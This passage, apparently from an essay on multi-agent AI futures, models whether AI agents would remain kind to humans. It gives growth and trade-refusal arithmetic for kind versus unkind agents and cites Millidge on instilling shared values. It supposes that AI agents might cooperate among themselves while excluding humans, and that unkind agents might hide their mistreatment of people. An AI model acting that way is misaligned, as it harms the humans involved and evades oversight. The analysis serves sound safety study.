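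Humans would fail the first condition and perhaps the second. AI agents might come to trust one another, form friendships and care about their reputations, but extend none of this to humans. One commenter on the published talk made this objection, comparing such agents to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements but which nobody values for their own sake.

Kindness to humans also has to survive competition from agents that lack it. Suppose kind and unkind agents start out equally common, but the kind ones grow 1% less each period because they use some of their resources to help humans. After 100 periods they make up about 27% of the population, and after 500 less than 1%. If developers or agents copy whatever grows fastest, kindness disappears even if no one decides to abandon it.

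Kind agents could prevent this by refusing to deal with the others. Suppose that trading with the whole population would add 10% to an agent's growth each period, and that trading with part of it adds proportionately less. If the kind agents are a share *k* of the population and each type trades only with its own, kindness grows faster when

10*k* − 1 > 10(1 − *k*),

which means that *k* must be more than 55%. Above that level, mistreating humans loses an agent more in trade than it saves. The kind agents' disposition has then supplied what was missing from the other two proposals, since it gives agents with leverage a reason to act on what humans tell them, and a reason to reject a rule that leaves humans out.

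The early composition of the population is therefore very important. Millidge recommends giving as many AI systems as possible shared values that are good for humans, so that those systems can band together against any that lack them. Humans can still influence the proportion of systems with these values, because they decide which models to train and release. But a widely used model with a hidden fault could shift the population the other way, since developers may run many copies of it.

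The refusals also depend on kind agents recognising the unkind ones. An agent that treats humans badly has an obvious reason to hide it, and its victims may be the only witnesses. They could report it, but that would help only if other agents believed them. If the victim were an infant or someone as ill as Carol, another agent would have to notice the neglect and care enough to investigate.
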